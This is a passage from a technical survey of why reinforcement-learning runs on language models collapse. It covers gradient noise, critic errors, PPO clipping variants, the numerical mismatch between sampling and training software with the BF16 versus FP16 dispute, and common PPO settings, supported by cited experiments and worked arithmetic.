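Lee and colleagues did two training runs with the same settings but different seeds. One changed slowly and harmlessly, while the other collapsed. Both started from 88.8% accuracy and an average of 5,553 tokens per answer.

| Training step | Stable run: accuracy | Stable run: tokens | Collapsed run: accuracy | Collapsed run: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
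| 200 | 86.2% | 5,142 | 87.8% | 4,753 |
| 400 | 88.6% | 4,678 | 87.8% | 2,778 |
| 600 | 88.0% | 3,937 | 80.6% | 1,634 |
| 800 | 87.0% | 2,977 | 67.8% | 970 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% | 2,571 | 55.8% | 984 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% | 2,255 | 59.6% | 591 |

In the collapsed run, answers shrank to half their original length by step 400, before accuracy changed. The stable run reached a similar length between steps 800 and 1,000 and lost almost no accuracy, so the warning sign was the speed of the drop rather than the length itself.

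Lin and colleagues recognised a collapse by a drop in average answer length, incomplete sentences among randomly displayed answers, and a sudden fall in reward. The critic's prediction error also rose sharply, either before the collapse or at the same time. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* that, in long runs with verifiable rewards, a steady decline in performance often comes with abnormal values of gradient size and entropy (how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are). Answers can also get longer, as they did with Zheng and colleagues' over-optimized policy, which also became more certain about each token.

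Some signs of a coming collapse are visible only inside the network. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, ran the current policy and the frozen starting model on the same text and compared their internal activations. They measured how much of the difference lay along the 10% of directions in which the starting model's activations vary most. For a random difference, that share would be 10%. In stable runs it stayed well below 10%. In runs that later collapsed, it became erratic and started to rise before the score visibly fell.

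### Noise in the gradient

The policy gradient is an average over every completion the policy could write, but each training step estimates it from only a few. With four completions and scores that spread as widely as in the earlier example, RLOO's baseline typically differs from the true mean by about 0.36. A completion that is 0.2 better than the true mean would then get a negative advantage, and lose probability, about 30% of the time. With 64 completions, the typical error is about 0.08, and the same mistake happens less than 1% of the time.

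A single score for the whole answer adds more noise. If a 500-token answer goes wrong at token 400, the negative advantage also lowers the probability of the 399 sound tokens before it. Shi and colleagues reduce this noise by having the model find where an attempt went wrong and restart from there, then training it only on what follows. If each token contributed equally and independently to the variance, leaving out a shared opening that makes up 60% of the answer would cut the variance by 60%. Tokens depend heavily on one another, so the actual reduction may be quite different.

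This kind of noise averages out over many steps, so it cannot by itself push the policy steadily in one wrong direction. It is still dangerous because the policy generates its own training data, and after one bad step it generates worse completions for the next batch. This danger may be modest with a pretrained policy, since Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest reward in preference tuning at λ = 1, the noisiest setting.

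### A critic that falls behind

PPO uses a critic to reduce the noise, but the critic's errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the expected reward is 0.5 before a token and 0.6 after it, so the token's true advantage is 0.1. If the critic correctly predicts 0.5 before the token but predicts only 0.2 after it, the difference is −0.3. At λ = 0, this difference is the entire advantage estimate, so PPO makes a helpful token less probable. The changed policy then produces text unlike what the critic was trained on, which can make the critic's predictions, and therefore the next advantage estimates, less accurate.

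The danger of this loop depends on λ. At λ = 1, the critic only supplies the baseline, so its errors make the gradient noisier but don't bias it.

Lin and colleagues suspected this loop when they saw the critic's error rise around each collapse. They tried raising, lowering and varying the critic's learning rate, with no significant improvement. They then tried restarting collapsed runs from the policy three iterations before the failure, with a fresh critic that they trained alone for one iteration before resuming. The new runs reached a much higher reward but still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 iterations.

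The restarts show that the policy was not yet certain to fail three iterations earlier, since training could continue from there. They are weaker evidence that the critic caused the failure. The critic's error would also rise if the policy had gone wrong first and started writing text that the critic could not predict, and later runs failed even with a fresh critic. Runs can also collapse without a critic, as those of Lee and colleagues did using GRPO, which has none.

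### One-sided clipping

PPO's clipping is supposed to prevent very large updates, but it limits the importance ratio on only one side. Huang and colleagues note that the ratio can range from 0 to 1 + ε for a token with a positive advantage, and from 1 − ε to infinity for a token with a negative advantage.

With a clip range of 0.2, a token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 5 has an unclipped term of 5 × (−1) = −5 and a clipped term of 1.2 × (−1) = −1.2. PPO uses the smaller of the two, −5, so the clip has no effect. The gradient of this term is the ratio times the advantage times ∇log π, so the update is five times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1.

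The update goes in the right direction, since the token belongs to a poor answer and has become more probable, but the formula sets no upper limit on the update's size. The opposite case is harmless because PPO multiplies the gradient by only 0.1 for a token with a positive advantage whose probability has dropped to a tenth of its earlier value.

No probability can exceed 100%, so a ratio of 5 is possible only for tokens that had a probability of at most 20% when the policy sampled them. The risk is therefore concentrated in unlikely tokens. It increases when developers make many updates from one batch, or when the sampling and training software compute different probabilities for the same token.

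*Dual clipping*, which researchers at Tencent introduced in 2020 for training agents to play a video game, adds a second limit for negative advantages:

$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\big),\ c\,\hat A_t\Big),\qquad \hat A_t<0,\; c>1$$

With c = 3, the token in the example contributes max(−5, −3) = −3. This is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the token doesn't affect the update. A token with a ratio of 2 is still below the limit, so the update still corrects it.

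*CISPO* (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimization), which the developer MiniMax introduced in 2025 with its M1 model, limits the weight on the gradient instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon)\big)\,\hat A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

The symbol sg means that the optimiser treats the weight as a fixed number and does not differentiate it. No token drops out, and none gets a weight above 1 + ε. For comparison, with ε = 0.2 and c = 3, the three rules multiply ∇log π by the following factors:

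| Advantage | Ratio | PPO | Dual clipping | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | −5 | 0 | −1.2 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −1.2 |
| +1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | +1.2 |

MiniMax made the change mainly because ordinary clipping was removing rare but useful tokens from the update as soon as they became more probable. These included the "wait" with which a model starts to check its own reasoning.

This arithmetic shows how a very large step can happen, but gives little indication of how often one ruins a run. Ahmadian and colleagues successfully tuned models to preferences without clipping. Dong and colleagues found that only 0.1% to 0.4% of tokens fell outside the clip range when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO. In that work, tighter clipping made the mismatch between sampling and training software grow faster, so a narrower range is not automatically safer.

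### Pushing answers down

Lowering the probability of a bad answer raises the probability of other answers, because the probabilities must sum to 1. The algorithm doesn't control which answers become more likely, and some of them may never have received a score.

Suppose a softmax policy chooses among four tokens with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and the algorithm lowers the probability of the first. One gradient step lowers that token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 60%, 28%, 6% and 6%. Most of the freed probability goes to the second most likely token, whether or not it is a good choice. In a real network, the tokens also share parameters, so the update affects other texts too.

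Shi and colleagues argue that this is how GRPO becomes unstable on hard tasks. Most completions fail, the updates mainly suppress confident errors, and the freed probability spreads across the vocabulary. They call the result "entropy collapse", although entropy rises in their account and most researchers use the term for a fall in entropy. Their argument depends on the errors being confident. If the algorithm in the example pushes down one of the 5% tokens instead, the probabilities become about 82%, 14%, 3% and 1%, and the policy becomes more certain.

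A second step in their argument, that many failures outweigh a few successes, is weaker because GRPO's advantages always add up to zero within a group. If one completion in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.65, and the seven wrong ones get about −0.38 each, or −2.65 in total. Any imbalance must come from something else, such as how the gradients of different answers combine.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose multiplying positive advantages by three. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation, ordinary GRPO collapsed after peaking at a reward of 0.389 when the sampling copy was updated every 10 steps. With the larger positive advantages, the run reached 0.778. But ordinary GRPO reached 0.742 without collapsing at an interval of 20, even though its samples were more out of date. Since Shi and colleagues report only one result for each setting, the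 collapse at 10 may have been partly due to chance. On GSM8K at an interval of 5, the remedy lowered the result from 0.673 to 0.520.

Huang and colleagues kept accuracy on new problems from declining by adding one correct completion from an earlier, good version of the policy to every group. They used only correct completions from that version because adding wrong ones drove the policy away from it and made training more unstable.

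#### Small penalties on wrong answers

In their length study, Lee and colleagues tested how little negative pressure is enough to make a run collapse. They wanted to shorten the model's reasoning, so they gave correct answers a brevity bonus with a weight of 0.3, and in some runs they also gave wrong answers a length-dependent penalty. They tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the smallest of which was one-thirtieth of the bonus weight. All three runs collapsed. By step 1,200, accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen from 88.8% to between 61.8% and 66.2%, and answer length had fallen from 5,553 tokens to between 901 and 1,453.

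GRPO's scaling suggests why such a small weight could matter. When every completion in a group is wrong but correctly formatted, their rewards differ only in the length penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, so a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 0.10. The policy then learns only about length from a group that would otherwise have taught it nothing.

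Lee and colleagues claim that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more alike. This is wrong because the differences from the mean shrink along with the standard deviation. In a group of 16, the size they used, no advantage can exceed about 3.9, and their own calculation for two completions gives an advantage of exactly 1. Their printed reward also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, but they assume the reverse in their explanation.

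The experiment is suggestive but small. It tested each penalty only once, and one of the two seeds without a penalty also collapsed. If every run with the brevity bonus had an even chance of collapsing, all three penalised runs would collapse one time in eight. The wider comparison of 11 reward designs gives the finding more support. Designs with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers consistently collapsed, while those that applied it only to correct answers, or used a fixed threshold, remained largely stable.

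### Early remedies and PPO-max

The best-known early attempt to prevent collapse in preference tuning is PPO-max, which Zheng and colleagues developed in 2023 after testing changes to PPO with a learned reward. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made no difference. Normalising the rewards and clipping extreme values steadied training for a while, but the policy kept drifting, which suggested that the instability would return in a longer run. Only a KL divergence penalty or an entropy bonus gave lasting stability, and the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings.

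PPO-max therefore combines a KL penalty with

- normalised and clipped rewards;
- a critic that starts as a copy of the reward model and trains alone before the policy starts to change;
- limits on the size of the gradient and on the critic's loss;
- a small store of old samples, so that the policy trains on recent ones;
- some ordinary language-model training alongside the reinforcement learning.

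With this combination, training remained stable for 10,000 steps. On harmlessness, human judges preferred the tuned English model in 62% of comparisons and its supervised starting point in 5%. On helpfulness, they preferred the tuned model in 44% and the starting point in 30%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than for the best final performance.

Lin and colleagues found that the KL penalty can also limit the final reward. Between coefficients of 0.3 and 0.05, a weaker penalty led to a higher reward, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before it could reach an even higher reward, and the result was worse than at 0.05. The pattern held across more than 20 runs. The threshold depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so 0.05 does not apply generally.

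### How often runs collapse

Nobody seems to have counted how often preference-tuning runs collapse, and the figures from other kinds of training vary widely. Shi and colleagues varied the update interval in 12 ordinary GRPO runs (counting the mathematics tests as one run per setting), and one collapsed. With OPMD, a related method, nine of 12 collapsed. Lee and colleagues tested different penalty weights, and four of five runs collapsed. Cai and colleagues found that training without their proposed safeguard eventually collapsed at every learning rate they tried. All these runs used verifiable or other task rewards. Researchers who want to demonstrate a stabiliser also have good reason to choose settings in which training fails.

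For preference tuning, the 2025 PPO runs by Malik and colleagues are more informative, because the team was comparing reward models rather than promoting a method for stabilising training. All 14 runs whose reward model was not deliberately poor finished above the policy's starting score. Collapse therefore does not appear to be the usual outcome with a current recipe and a reasonable reward model. Developers may still have lost runs while working out the recipe, and papers rarely report such failures.

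These runs, the 10,000 steps of PPO-max, and a run with verifiable rewards all count against the claim that reinforcement learning on language models is inherently unstable. In the run with verifiable rewards, Cai and colleagues watched for the change in activations described above and, when it appeared, removed the part of the gradient that pointed along the affected directions. Training then remained stable for 2,000 steps while scores kept improving. Removing random directions instead gave a result close to that of the unprotected run, so the benefit did not come simply from shrinking the gradient. Cai and colleagues did not test the method on preference tuning.

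There is better support for a weaker claim, that a run that is going well can fail later without a KL penalty or some other restraint. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, found that strong performance and fragility can occur together. They trained a simulated running robot with three algorithms, which reached comparable scores, and then abruptly raised the learning rate for a moment. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 remained stable. For language models, they rely on reports of sudden jumps in the loss during the pretraining of GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA, which involved no reinforcement learning. The evidence shows that a high score does not guarantee that a run will survive a disturbance, but it does not show that better policies are more fragile.

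## When the sampling and training software disagree about probabilities

A run can also collapse because of the software that carries out the algorithm. Developers usually sample completions with a fast inference program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training program, such as FSDP or Megatron. Even with the same weights, the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities. The policy gradient formula holds only for completions sampled from the current policy, but the inference program in effect samples from a slightly different one. Researchers call this the *training–inference mismatch*, and it was not widely recognised as a source of instability until 2025.

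The probabilities differ because the two programs add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In BF16, the 16-bit number format most common in training, adding 0.002 to 1 four times in a row gives 1, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the four small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives about 1.008. The orders differ because the inference program generates one token at a time, while the training program processes a whole completion at once with different low-level routines (*kernels*). Even the number of completions in a batch can change the order.

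*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learval via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the most likely next token was "that" in vLLM, but a colon and a line break in the training program, which used the same weights. Most differences are far smaller. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gap in a batch could reach 1, which is a factor of 2.7 in that token's probability.

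### From rounding errors to a biased update

Suppose the training program gives two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each, while the inference program gives them 51% and 49%. Both tokens lead to equally good answers, with an advantage of +1. If the samples came from the training program's distribution, the updates for the two tokens would cancel out on average. Because they come from the inference program's distribution, the average gradient for the first token's logit is 0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01, which raises that token's probability. If the inference program's rounding error persists after it receives the new weights, the updates continue to favor the first token.

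Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the general case as follows, building on an analysis by Marek and Ryabinin:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[a\,s]=\bar a\,\bar s+\mathrm{Cov}_q(a,s),\qquad \bar s=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

In this equation, q and p_θ are the inference and training programs' distributions over the next token, s is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability under p_θ, and a is the expected advantage after that token. Bars mark averages over q. The first term, called the *drift*, is zero when the programs agree. Otherwise it pulls the policy towards the inference program's distribution where the average advantage is positive and away from it where the average is negative. The baselines of RLOO and GRPO don't remove the drift, because they make the advantages average to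 zero only over all completions of a prompt. The average is still positive partway through a promising answer and negative after a mistake.

Errors in log-probability also add up over a completion. If the per-token errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01, the total error for a 10,000-token completion has a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The two programs' probabilities for the whole completion then typically differ by a factor of about 2.7.

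An error of 0.01 per token is realistic. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, reports an absolute log-probability difference of 0.0122 for Qwen3-4B in BF16. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026), which studies a related kind of training, measured a KL divergence of 0.0008 per token for ordinary vLLM in BF16. For small errors, the divergence is half the variance of the log-probability difference, so 0.0008 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.04 per token, or 4 over 10,000 tokens.

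*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the completion's length. Every token contributes its own error, and an early difference also changes the text that later tokens depend on. The bound is a worst case, so actual errors may grow more slowly.

### Training with the mismatch removed

The best evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse comes from VeXact, an inference program built for *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*. VeXact runs the same model code as the training program and uses *batch-invariant kernels*, which add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, so the two programs' probabilities match to the last bit.

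The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using REINFORCE and one update per batch. With vLLM, the run began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training stayed stable, and the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME 2024 score 0.534.

With GRPO, developers must also choose how to obtain the old probability in the importance ratio. The training program can recompute it, or the inference program can pass on the value it used. The researchers tried both with Qwen3-1.7B:

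- With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. The ratio was wrong because its denominator did not describe the program that had sampled the tokens.
- With the inference program's own probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The denominator was now right, but the optimiser was still improving the training program's version of the policy, and part of that improvement did not carry over to the inference program.
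- With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. Further runs with two other random seeds also remained stable.

### Stale weights, low precision and routers

Numerical error is only one source of mismatch. To avoid leaving hardware idle, many systems sample and train at the same time. In this *asynchronous* training, the inference program keeps using old weights until the next synchronisation. Li and colleagues split the total error on a token into two parts:

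$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\mathrm{old}}}+\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{old}}}{q}$$

where p_old is the training program's probability with the old weights. The second part, the numerical discrepancy, stayed roughly constant in their runs. The first part, the *policy lag*, grows with every update. Any bias that it adds to one update also increases the lag for the next, so the error can feed on itself.

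Number formats with fewer bits increase the numerical discrepancy, but developers use them because they are fast. According to LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 chip is twice as high in the 8-bit format FP8 as in BF16, and four times as high in the 4-bit format FP4.

The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can make the router choose another expert, which then affects all later layers. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the errors in an ordinary (*dense*) model clustered tightly around zero. In a mixture-of-experts model, most errors were also small, but a few were very large, and large errors were more common when the two programs chose different experts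 in more layers.

### Correcting the update

The standard correction multiplies each token's gradient by a weight equal to the training program's probability for that token divided by the inference program's. If the inference program samples a token too often, each occurrence counts for less. The exact weights are right on average but can be very noisy. Yu and colleagues' measurements on a trained mixture-of-experts model imply an average squared weight of about 23, compared with 1 without the correction.

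*Truncated importance sampling* therefore replaces k with min(k, C), and *masked importance sampling* drops tokens whose weight is above C. With C = 2, a token with a weight of 5 counts twice under truncation and not at all under masking. Both bring back some of the bias. Yu and colleagues show that a fixed limit also treats tokens unevenly, because

$$k-1=(1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

where p is the training program's probability and ε is the gap between the programs' log-odds for the token. With ε = 1, the weight is 1.86 for a token with a probability of 50%, but only 1.02 for one with a probability of 99%. They let the limit depend on the token's probability, and this gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

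A correction can also give each completion a single weight, the product of its token weights. This accounts for the text leading up to each token, which separate token weights ignore, but it is even noisier. If the log of the product has a standard deviation of 1, as in the 10,000-token example, a weighted batch is about as informative as an unweighted batch 37% of its size.

*Group sequence policy optimization* (GSPO), which developers of the Qwen models introduced in 2025, uses a different ratio for the whole completion:

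$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

GSPO averages the log-ratio over a completion's tokens before exponentiating, so a total log-ratio of 1 over 10,000 tokens gives a ratio of 1.0001. It clips completions as a whole, and errors on single tokens matter much less. It does not correct the mismatch directly, because both probabilities in the ratio come from the training software.

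Which correction works depends on the source of the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle whose answers a program can check. One sampler used the current weights in FP8, and the other used BF16 but kept the initial weights throughout. *Score centering* subtracts the average gradient under the sampler's distribution, which removes the drift caused by the mismatch.

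| Correction | Test accuracy, FP8 sampler | Test accuracy, stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with a matching sampler. Simple corrections were enough for the FP8 sampler, but none fully made up for stale model weights. Li and colleagues suggest synchronising the sampler whenever the importance weights become so uneven that the effective sample size falls below half the batch size. Their models were small and their stale sampler was an extreme case, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about systems that synchronise every few steps.

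### Removing the mismatch at its source

Using the same batch-invariant kernels in both programs removes the numerical discrepancy, but it slows training and doesn't correct for stale weights. For mixture-of-experts models, *router replay* records which experts the inference program chose and makes the training program use those experts too, which removes the router disagreements but leaves ordinary rounding differences.

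A third approach is to use a more precise number format. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that BF16 was the root cause of the mismatch and that the older FP16 format "effectively eliminates" it. Both formats have 16 bits, but FP16 uses 10 of them for the fraction and BF16 uses 7. The next number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16, so rounding in FP16 is eight times finer.

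In exchange, FP16 covers a much narrower range. Its largest value is about 65,000, and very small gradients round to zero. Training programs therefore multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divide the gradients by it afterwards. If a value becomes too large, the program skips the update.

### The dispute over FP16

Qi and colleagues tested their claim on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. In BF16, ordinary GRPO collapsed after peaking at 73% accuracy in the VeRL training framework and 84% in Oat, another framework. Truncating the token weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but those runs collapsed too. GSPO runs lasted longer than the runs with truncation. Masking whole completions prevented collapse,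 but learning was slow and accuracy stopped at 95%.

With FP16 in both programs, accuracy reached 99%, and a plain policy gradient with importance weights did about as well as the more complex methods. BF16 training became stable when the inference program used 32-bit numbers, but sampling was then almost three times slower. The training format and the algorithm stayed the same, so the improved stability supports the claim that precision matters. FP16 was also more stable in runs with larger models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

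*Beyond Precision* offered a different diagnosis four months later. Zhang and colleagues found that the mismatch and the noise in the gradient increased together during training. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small without changing the number format. In their FP16 test, training collapsed much as it had in BF16.

| | Qi and colleagues, main test | Zhang and colleagues |
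|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Training problems | 1,460, of medium difficulty | About 13,000 |
| Completions per batch | 64 prompts × 8 | 64 prompts × 16 |
| Updates per batch | 4 | 1 |
| Length limit | 8,000 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Result in BF16 | Collapse after a peak of 73% or 84% | Collapse around step 300 (4B model) |
| Result in FP16 | Stable, about 99% | Collapse |
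| Proposed remedy | FP16 | Lower the learning rate during the run |

Their remedy is to lower the learning rate on a schedule set by a warning sign, a sudden jump in answer length. In their runs, the average answer grew to three or four times its length at around step 110 with the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 with the 8-billion-parameter model. They halve the learning rate at regular intervals of about 1.8 times that step number, until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. For small steps, halving the learning rate halves the expected progress but cuts the damage from gradient noise to a quarter. With the smaller model, halving every 125 or 204 steps prevented collapse, while halving every 250 steps only delayed it. The same schedule also stabilised the FP16 run. The factor of 1.8 comes from only two models, so it may not suit others.

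Run length alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. In one of Qi and colleagues' further tests, which trained only a small set of added weights, BF16 collapsed after about 600 steps while FP16 remained stable. But the two studies differ in their models, problems and number of updates per batch. Zhang and colleagues also report only one FP16 comparison, and they do not name the model or give numbers in the text. Their result shows that FP16 does not guarantee stability, but not how often it fails.

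The two accounts could both be right if either problem can start a collapse. In some runs, the mismatch biases the updates until the policy deteriorates. In others, noisy updates may damage the policy first, moving its weights to values where rounding errors have larger effects. The mismatch would rise in both cases, but FP16 would prevent only the first kind of collapse. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' run with VeXact at the original learning rate could distinguish the two. If the run still collapsed, the mismatch could not be the cause, and if it remained stable, FP16 must have left too much of the mismatch in place.

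### Later tests of FP16

Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, came closest to repeating the original test. They used the same starting model and the same 1,460 problems, but larger batches. BF16 runs collapsed only when a set of compiler optimisations in vLLM was on. Turning these off prevented the collapse and slowed each step by less than 2%. They saw this with two models and every vLLM version they tried, from 0.12 to 0.17. The result is consistent with Qi and colleagues' claim that the mismatch can cause a collapse, but it suggests that the software setting matters as much as the format.

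They also found a benefit of FP16 unrelated to the mismatch. Training programs keep a precise 32-bit copy of each weight and round it to 16 bits for use. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a typical update is about 0.000001, but a median-sized weight must move by about 0.00006 before its BF16 value changes. After four updates, only 1.2% of the BF16 weights had changed, compared with 9.2% in FP16. Models therefore learned faster in FP16 even when the two programs' probabilities matched exactly, so faster learning alone is not evidence of a smaller mismatch.

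Nazemi and colleagues matched FP16's speed in BF16 by rounding the weights up or down at random, with probabilities that make the rounded weights correct on average. Doubling the learning rate also worked, but at high rewards the policy drifted about 1.5 times as far from the reference model. FP16 was less practical at a larger scale. In preliminary runs with a 397-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks, values often exceeded FP16's range, and each time the run lost an update and the completions sampled for it.

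Two smaller comparisons from 2026 also favour FP16, though less strongly. In *Relax*, FP16 cut the log-probability difference from 0.0122 to 0.0016 and sped up early learning, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* found that FP16, combined with a fix to the clipping, prevented the loss of variety that occurred in BF16 when Qwen3-8B learned to operate simulated apps. The clipping fix may account for some of that improvement.

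The evidence supports measuring the mismatch and reducing it by whichever method suits the model, but it does not establish BF16 as the single root cause.

### What carries over to preference tuning

All the reinforcement learning experiments in this section used rewards computed by a program, mostly for correct answers to mathematics problems, and none used a learned reward model. Preference tuning uses the same software and so has the same mismatch, but the effects may be milder because preference tuning usually includes a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues used no such penalty, and neither did Qi and colleagues in their larger runs.

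Answers in preference tuning are also usually shorter. With errors of 0.01 per token, the log-ratio of a 300-token answer has a standard deviation of 0.17, so the two programs' probabilities for the answer typically differ by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 2.7 for 10,000 tokens. The worst-case bound on the gradient error is about 1,100 times smaller, because it grows with the square of the length. Corrections that weight whole completions should therefore be much less noisy. This advantage disappears if the policy writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

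Some of the damage occurs at individual tokens, so even short answers can be affected. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-0.6B only had to learn to stop immediately, with a reward equal to minus the answer's length. When the training program used 32-bit precision and the inference program used BF16, the model failed to learn within 100 steps. Hugging Face traced this to PPO's clipping. Rounding differences pushed some importance ratios past the clip limit, so those tokens dropped out of the update even though their probabilities under the policy had not changed. Using BF16 in both programs solved the problem, even though it made the training program less precise. Raising the learning rate tenfold also worked. *Beyond Precision* lowers the learning rate instead, but it does so to stop models from losing what they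 have learned, whereas this model had failed to start learning.

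## The many settings and how much they matter

A developer has to choose about ten settings for a PPO run. Testing three values of each in every combination would take 59,049 runs, so most people copy the settings of a run that worked and change one or two. The risk of doing this depends on how much the results vary with the settings, and published findings on that differ widely.

### The settings of a PPO run

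The table lists common values from published recipes. The setting λ is part of *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), the formula PPO uses to spread credit over the tokens.

| Setting | Common values | What it controls | What goes wrong | RLOO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Size of each weight update | Too low: little learning. Too high: collapse | Keep |
| Batch size | 200 to 1,000 completions | Number of completions per round of sampling | Too small: noisy gradient. Too large: few rounds of fresh samples | Keep |
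| Epochs per batch | 1 to 4 | How often training reuses a batch | Too many: updates rely on stale completions | Keep |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | How far a token's probability can move before its gradient stops | Too narrow: slow learning. Too wide: very large steps | GRPO keeps it, RLOO can do without |
| KL coefficient β | 0.01 to 0.1 with a learned reward, about 0.001 or zero with a verifiable one | Pull towards the reference model | Too low: drift and over-optimization. Too high: the policy barely changes | Keep |
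| Critic's weight in the loss | 0.1 | Influence of the critic's error on the update | Too low: the critic lags. Too high: it disturbs a policy that shares its network | Drop |
| Critic's starting point | Copy of the reward model, or a new output layer on the policy | Quality of the first advantages | Untrained critic: misleading early updates | Drop |
| GAE's λ | 0.95 to 1 | Reliance on the critic's predictions | Too low: the critic's errors bias the update. High: more noise | Drop |
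| Sampling temperature | 0.7 to 1 | Variety of the completions | Too low: completions too alike to compare. Too high: incoherent text | Keep |
| Completions per prompt | 1 | Amount of sampling for each prompt | Too few: noisy baseline. Too many: high cost | Add as a key setting, 2 to 64 |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | Not used | Scale of the advantages within a prompt | Exaggerates tiny differences in score | GRPO adds it |

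Without a critic, developers have three fewer settings to choose, but the number of completions per prompt matters much more because those completions supply the baseline.

These ranges depend on the training method and algorithm. The learning rates apply when training changes all of the policy's weights. *LoRA*, which saves memory by training only a small set of added weights, needs higher rates. In *LLMZERO*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ to train Qwen3-4B with LoRA on one task.

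The right clip range depends on the algorithm. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on training with verifiable rewards, recommends a range of about 0.0003 for GSPO and says that GRPO's 0.2 makes a GSPO run fail at once with invalid numbers. GSPO averages the log-ratio over all tokens, so the ratio for a 1,000-token completion reaches 1.2 only when the completion has become about 10⁷⁹ (1.2¹⁰⁰⁰) times more probable, which makes a clip range of 0.2 effectively no limit. At 0.0003, clipping starts when the completion has become about 1.35 times more probable.

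### Settings hidden in the code

Two programs can use the same values for everything in the table and still train differently because their implementation details differ. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) documents more than 20 such details from a reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. The reproduction used learned rewards and Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are old, but developers writing training code today still face most of the same choices.

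One detail is *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If dropout stays on, the same policy gives the same token a different probability on each pass, so the importance ratio is no longer 1 before the first update. Huang and colleagues therefore disabled it.

#### Reward normalisation

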